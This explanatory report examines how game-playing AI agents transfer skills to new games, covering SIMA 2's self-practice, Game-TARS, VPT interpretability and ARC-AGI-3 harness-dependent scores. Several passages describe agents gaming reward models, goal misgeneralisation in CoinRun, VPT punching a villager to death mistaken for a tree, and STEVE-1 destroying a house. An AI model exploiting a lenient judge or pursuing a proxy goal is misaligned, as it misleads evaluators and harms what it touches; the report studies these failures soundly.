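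DeepMind chose ASKA partly to avoid this problem, because the game first went on sale in June 2024. But the game had been out for about 18 months when the SIMA 2 paper appeared, so Gemini may have trained on some text about it. NitroGen has no language model, so written guides can't explain its gains.

The choice of tasks can also make a new game look easier than it is. In ASKA, a program checked for success by reading text on the screen, examining the colours of pixels or recording the agent's key presses. This limits the test to outcomes these methods can detect, such as opening the right menu, and there is no obvious way to check whether a village is well laid out. NitroGen's agent can't take instructions, so its tasks all start from a scene that makes clear what to do. The agent also reacts to a single frame at a time, and the game pauses while it chooses its next actions.

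The developers of these agents chose the tasks and ran the tests themselves. Outsiders can repeat at least some of the work on NitroGen because NVIDIA released the dataset, weights and software for controlling the games. Lee and colleagues also released their models and code. DeepMind gave early access to SIMA 2 only to a small group of academics and game developers.

### How SIMA 2 practises in a new game

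In the held-out tests so far, the agents either had no training on the new game or learned it from recordings. DeepMind also let SIMA 2 practise in ASKA without any human demonstrations of the game. This is closer to the problem that a developer faces when nobody has recorded the behaviour that they want. The procedure has five steps:

1. A Gemini model, the task setter, looks at the current state of the game and gives the agent an instruction that it can probably carry out.
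2. SIMA 2 attempts the task with the keyboard and mouse.
3. A separate Gemini model watches the video and scores the attempt from 0 to 100, using written criteria. These cover whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
4. The attempt and its score go into a dataset, and SIMA 2 trains on this dataset.
5. The improved agent plays again. The task setter receives the agent's latest results, so it can choose tasks that exercise its weaker skills.

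*SIMA 2* doesn't give the formula for how the scores affect training. The agent might imitate only its best attempts, or it might learn from every attempt in proportion to its score. Jelley and colleagues used both approaches in Bleeding Edge.

The task setter helps with rare rewards by supplying intermediate goals, such as picking up sticks before building a shelter. VPT used a handwritten list of such steps, while Gemini produces one during play.

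DeepMind first tested the procedure without the task setter, on a fixed list of tasks such as gathering berries, putting out a campfire and opening a hut's menu. SIMA 2 initially scored above 50 on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of training, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score passed that of people who had played ASKA for several hours.

This improvement is hard to interpret because the same Gemini model scored both the practice attempts and the final test. If it wrongly gives a high score to an agent that stands near a campfire without putting it out, training will reinforce that behaviour and it will appear as progress in the final scores. Agents in Atari exploited frozen reward models in a similar way. DeepMind adjusted the scoring instructions to match human preferences on a small set of recordings, but those recordings can't cover everything an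 agent might learn to do later. The criteria may also favour the agent over people, since a human player who stops to look around on the way to the berries could lose points for unnecessary actions.

A second experiment gives better evidence. DeepMind ran the full procedure, with the task setter concentrating on skills needed to progress in the game. A person then gave the agent step-by-step instructions in a new game. It got much further than SIMA 2 had before practice and built a shelter within an hour. A generous judge can't explain this result, because the game's rules determine whether the player has enough materials and whether a shelter exists. The agent had also learned to use ASKA's crafting menu, which it had struggled with at first and which is unlike those in its training games. But because a person supplied the plan, the experiment shows only that the agent could carry out the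 steps.

The paper's abstract says that SIMA 2 can learn new skills "from scratch in a new environment". The agent learned without demonstrations of ASKA, but it began with what it had learned from ten other environments and could already do some of the tasks. DeepMind did not report giving the same practice to a Gemini model without gameplay training. With a success rate of a few per cent, such a model would have had far fewer good attempts to learn from.

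DeepMind also tested whether practice in one kind of scene helps in another. It used Genie 3, a model that generates realistic scenes an agent can move around in. SIMA 2 practised finding things in city scenes, such as a lollipop in a sweet shop, and its score rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also improved on most of the test tasks in natural scenes, where it had not practised. Gemini again provided both the training and test scores.

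### When earlier training gets in the way

Pretraining can also make an agent worse at a new game, which researchers call negative transfer. The Game-TARS researchers saw this in how their agent used the controls. If a game's instructions assigned jumping to the up arrow, the agent might still press the space bar, because that was the jump key in most of its training games. It also tended to press common keys such as W regardless of what was on the screen.

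To break these habits, the researchers randomly changed the keys in the training data. In one recording, for example, they might replace every W with an X and tell the agent that X means "move forward". The agent could then predict the right key only by using the instructions. They also multiplied all the mouse movements in a recording by a random factor. The same movement can turn the player's view by very different amounts in different games, so the agent has to work out the sensitivity from the effects of its earlier actions.

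*Game-TARS* also changed the loss, halving the weight of an action each time it is repeated. In more than 90% of steps, the recorded player was doing the same thing as in the step before, so an agent could otherwise get a low loss by always repeating its last action. If a player holds down W for 20 steps, those steps now have a total weight of just under 2, while a single change of key has a weight of 1. This puts more emphasis on the moments when the player decides to do something else.

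In Atari, using a larger pretrained network sometimes hurt performance after finetuning on held-out games. The CQL models did much worse as they grew, while the transformer improved. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to CQL training becoming less stable in larger networks.

Learning to play games can also damage a model's other abilities. SIMA 2 scored lower than the original Gemini model by 8% on a coding test, 15% on a mathematics test and 20% on a science test, in relative terms. DeepMind calls this "only a minor regression", which seems to understate the drop in science. The scores fell even though DeepMind had mixed Gemini's original kinds of training data with the gameplay, a precaution similar to replayed cloning in NetHack. The Game-TARS researchers also ended up mixing their data, after a model trained on gameplay, reasoning and general data in separate stages performed worse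 than one trained on everything at once.

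## What success after finetuning shows about general capability

SIMA 2 built a shelter in ASKA after practising there, and VPT crafted diamond pickaxes after the equivalent of more than 20 years of play. Such results could mean that the agent already had broad skills after pretraining, and that finetuning mainly brought out the ones the task needed. They could also mean that pretraining gave the agent a useful starting point, from which finetuning built a policy that works for one task and little else.

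### What each reading assumes and predicts

On the hidden-ability reading, recordings of thousands of players contain the skills for many goals, and imitation stores at least some of these skills in the network. The agent seldom shows them because it behaves like a typical player and nothing tells it which goal to pursue. On the specialist reading, reinforcement learning fits the policy to one reward, one set of controls and the situations that come up during training, because it strengthens only actions that the agent tries and that earn reward.

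The readings differ first on how much finetuning a task should need. If the skill is already there, a short period of training should be enough even for a complicated task, but if finetuning has to build the skill, the amount of training should increase with each new step. VPT's figures can support either view. Its reinforcement learning took 480 GPU-days, about 7% of the roughly 6,500 that OpenAI used to pretrain a network twice the size. But it also took more than 200,000 hours of play, about three times the hours of video used for pretraining.

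An agent with broad ability should also cope with unseen variants of the task, such as a different landscape, different tools or a new goal position. A specialist should do worse when something changes that was constant in training.

The hidden-ability reading predicts that skills outside the target survive finetuning, while the specialist reading predicts that they fade. The NetHack experiments found severe forgetting, but this doesn't show that the agent lacked broad ability to begin with. An agent can have many skills after pretraining and few after finetuning, so both readings can be true of the same agent at different times. Both can also be true of different steps in one task. Before finetuning, VPT could chop trees and make crafting tables, but it had never made a pickaxe.

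### Controls that help to tell them apart

Researchers can use six controls, each of which leaves something open.

| Control | What it helps to establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The same training from random weights | Whether pretraining mattered | Whether it supplied the skill or only made the first rewards reachable |
| Zero-shot score | What the agent does before finetuning | Skills that it has but rarely shows |
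| Equal data and compute | Whether the gain comes from pretraining rather than from extra training | Which parts of the pretraining helped |
| Held-out variants of the task | Whether success depends on details of the training | Whether a failure comes from lost skill or from the wrong goal |
| Retest of old skills | Whether finetuning narrowed the agent | How quickly the agent could relearn them |
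| Count of human design | How much of the solution people supplied | How to compare different kinds of help |

Suppose a pretrained agent completes a task in 5% of attempts before finetuning and 80% afterwards. If an agent with random weights reaches 70% after the same training, pretraining added only ten percentage points. If it stays at zero, pretraining was essential for that amount of training, but finetuning could have either brought out an ability the agent already had or taught it a new one. VPT's randomly initialised agent earned almost no reward. We would expect this whether the pretrained agent had a latent ability to mine diamonds or only chopped enough trees to start earning reward and learned the rest during finetuning.

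A low zero-shot score is also ambiguous, because a short test can miss a skill that finetuning would quickly strengthen. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time has an 82% chance of failing 20 attempts in a row. To check for such a skill, researchers can run many more attempts or, if the agent accepts instructions, describe the goal in several ways.

"Equal compute" can mean equal finetuning compute or equal total compute, including pretraining. NitroGen gave the pretrained and randomly initialized networks the same finetuning, which shows whether an existing pretrained agent is worth using. Testing whether pretraining was worth the compute would also require training the randomly initialized network for as long as pretraining took.

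Human design is the hardest to measure. VPT's list of rewarded items, DreamerV3's one-step crafting and Dreamer 4's fixed sequence of instructions each solved part of the problem before the agent started. Such help has no common unit, but researchers can remove one piece at a time and measure how much performance drops.

### CoinRun: the skill carries over but the goal does not

Researchers have studied held-out variants most closely in a much simpler game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a 2D platform game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and only the coin earns a reward. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on some and test it on others.

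In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with the coin in its usual place, then moved it to random places the agent could reach. The agents still reached the end of the level competently but generally ignored the coin. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. The researchers counted it separately from capability failures, in which the agent died or got stuck.

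Unlike VPT's phantom crafting, this failure didn't come from a faulty reward. Let R be 1 when the agent takes the coin and R′ be 1 when it reaches the right-hand end. In the training levels, both happen at the same moment, so for every policy π

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[R\mid\pi]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[R'\mid\pi].$$

The training reward does not favour an agent that looks for the coin over one that just runs to the right. More practice on the same kind of level would not change this.

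Di Langosco and colleagues found that goal misgeneralisation became less common as they made training more varied by placing the coin randomly in more of the levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that a little variety can be enough. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find it anywhere.

The success rate alone can hide the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), when the coin was moved, an agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels still got it in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent seems mostly to have picked up coins that were in its way, and the paper suggests that the agent's small lead may come from avoiding monsters and lava. A test on held-out variants therefore needs an estimate of how often an agent would succeed by accident.

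The CoinRun agents learned a single game without broad pretraining, but finetuning a pretrained agent with a reward can leave the same ambiguity. If every training world for the house-building agent had a river beside the building site, the agent might learn to look for rivers. It could then build good houses in a thousand new worlds with this layout but go to the wrong place when the site was on a hill.

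### Looking inside VPT

Researchers can also examine the finetuned network itself. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues studied the VPT agent that OpenAI had trained to make diamond pickaxes. They asked how it stays on a task that takes three to ten minutes when its memory holds only 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds.

VPT's network has 64 attention heads, which combine information from the current frame and earlier ones. Each head gives every frame in memory a weight, and frames with larger weights contribute more to the result. Plots of these weights during play show that the heads gave most weight to the last three or four frames and to a few older frames that showed events such as a block of cobblestone breaking or the message that appears when a player first makes a stone pickaxe.

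The researchers suggest that the agent uses recent frames to work out what it is doing and older ones to work out which stage of the task it has reached. They call this speculative, but another test shows that the agent relies on its memory. When they erased that memory at every step, the agent barely managed to chop one log and never crafted anything.

They also switched off the attention heads' outputs one at a time, running 8,192 tests for each frame of a 15-second recording. These changes affected the agent's choice only when it was undecided, and made no difference when it was almost certain to attack or almost certain not to. This suggests that no single output controls the agent's strongest habits, though the researchers did not test combinations of outputs.

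In other tests, the researchers gave the agent enough logs for a crafting table at the start of an episode. In the first attempt, it dropped the logs and went to chop trees. It did not do this again for more than 500 episodes, and in most of those it used the logs and carried on with the task. It also coped when the researchers moved items to different places in its inventory. These results show that VPT had learned more than a fixed sequence of actions, although the changes were small and within one game.

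### When VPT mistakes a villager for a tree

Jucys and colleagues then looked for a situation that would mislead the agent. Image networks often recognise objects by features that tend to accompany them, so the researchers placed a villager in brown clothes under leaves, where a tree trunk would be, and used invisible blocks to keep the villager from moving. In about 30% of episodes, the agent punched the villager to death, which takes around 20 punches. In ordinary villages, the agent sometimes attacked villagers standing under trees, but it stopped attacking when they ran away.

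The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, but it differs from the CoinRun case. VPT still seems to have been seeking wood but to have misjudged where the wood was. In one episode it attacked the villager and then opened its inventory, as it normally does after attacking a tree. When a real tree stood nearby, the network's output depended slightly more on the tree than on the villager, so it could still partly distinguish the two.

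The error was hard to remove without making the agent less capable. When the researchers allowed it to attack only if it gave attacking a probability above 99%, it left the villager alone. It could still chop a tree and make a wooden pickaxe, but then it got stuck trying to dig through grass because the restriction also blocked attacks it needed.

It isn't clear whether pretraining or finetuning caused the confusion. A policy trained only on recordings might make the same mistake, because players rarely face a villager who stands still beneath leaves. Reinforcement learning might also have made the confusion worse by rewarding the agent for attacking anything that looked like a trunk. Jucys and colleagues studied only one version of the network and compare their work to a biology laboratory with a single rat. Running the same test on VPT before and after reinforcement learning would help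 settle the question. The researchers also briefly tried STEVE-1, which is built on VPT, and it spent several minutes destroying a house when they told it to chop trees in a village.

### General models in unfamiliar games

Testing a general model on a new game without training it on that game avoids some of these difficulties. The model's weights stay fixed while it plays, so finetuning can't have turned it into a specialist in that game. Anything it learns about the rules has to come from its earlier moves and whatever record of them it keeps.

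ARC-AGI-3, a set of 2D puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests this. The games give no instructions, so a player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize keeps some games hidden so developers can't train models to memorise them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports that people can solve every game.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so 60% doesn't mean that a model solved 60% of the games. To set the standard, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Leaving out people who gave up makes the standard harder to reach. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

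General models did very badly on ARC-AGI-3 at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under one set of test conditions and 99.9% under a more favourable set. In one run under the latter, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

Astra kept notes in a shorthand it made up as it played. One note recorded the turn, where the character was, which way it was facing and that it was carrying nothing. Others set out the rules of the game and a sequence of planned moves. DreamerV3 also learned a model of its game, but only by adjusting its weights over long practice.

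This is more direct evidence of general ability than VPT's diamonds, but it covers a narrower kind of play. The games wait for the player's next move, always respond in the same way and have fixed goals. The model also receives each frame as text, whereas VPT had to make out trees and ore in a small moving image and choose 20 actions a second. Although the test games are hidden, the model could have practiced on similar ones, since anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra has reached artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

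### Why the same model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model, returns the model's moves, and determines what the model can remember between moves. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it keeps. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long.

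ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but the gap between the adapter and the Standard harness is more than 35 points at every effort level. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with no reasoning effort on the adapter than with maximum effort on the Standard harness.

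OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

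The adapter doesn't change the model's weights and, according to ARC Prize, gives it no information about particular games. The higher score therefore reflects what Astra can do when it keeps track of what it has worked out. Similarly, when VPT collapsed without its memory, its weights still contained the skills but it could no longer use them.

Which score better represents general ability is open to argument. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare developers' models under the same conditions, and it believes a future general intelligence should be able to manage with its own notes. One argument for the adapter is that the people who set the human standard did not forget their reasoning after every move. Another is that OpenAI trains and deploys its models with these memory features, so removing them puts the model in an unfamiliar situation. The adapter score seems to be the better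 measure of whether the whole system can learn a new game, and the Standard score the better measure of how well the model decides what to write down.

Comparing one model's adapter score with another's Standard score is misleading. TNW notes that many reports, including its own, compare Astra's adapter score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's Standard score of 7.8%. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement over Sol.

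Newer results show the same gap. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% in November 2026. These appear to be adapter scores, since the same list gives GPT-6 99.95%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a short news report, gives Standard scores of 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8% for Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 97.5% with an adapter. If these figures are right, the best models score within 3 points of each other with adapters but are spread over about 31 points without them, and the order at the top changes too.

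A high score also doesn't show that a system is general. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's 2026 competition for ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's Standard score. Competition entries are built for this benchmark and run under tight compute limits. ARC Prize (2026) describes an earlier Tufa Labs entry as a small language model that plays by writing and running Python code. The conditions differ too much to rank the two systems, but a purpose-built player and a general model can evidently reach similar scores. Testing both on a game in a different format, such as a 3D game played with a mouse and keyboard, would show how much of each system's ability carries over.
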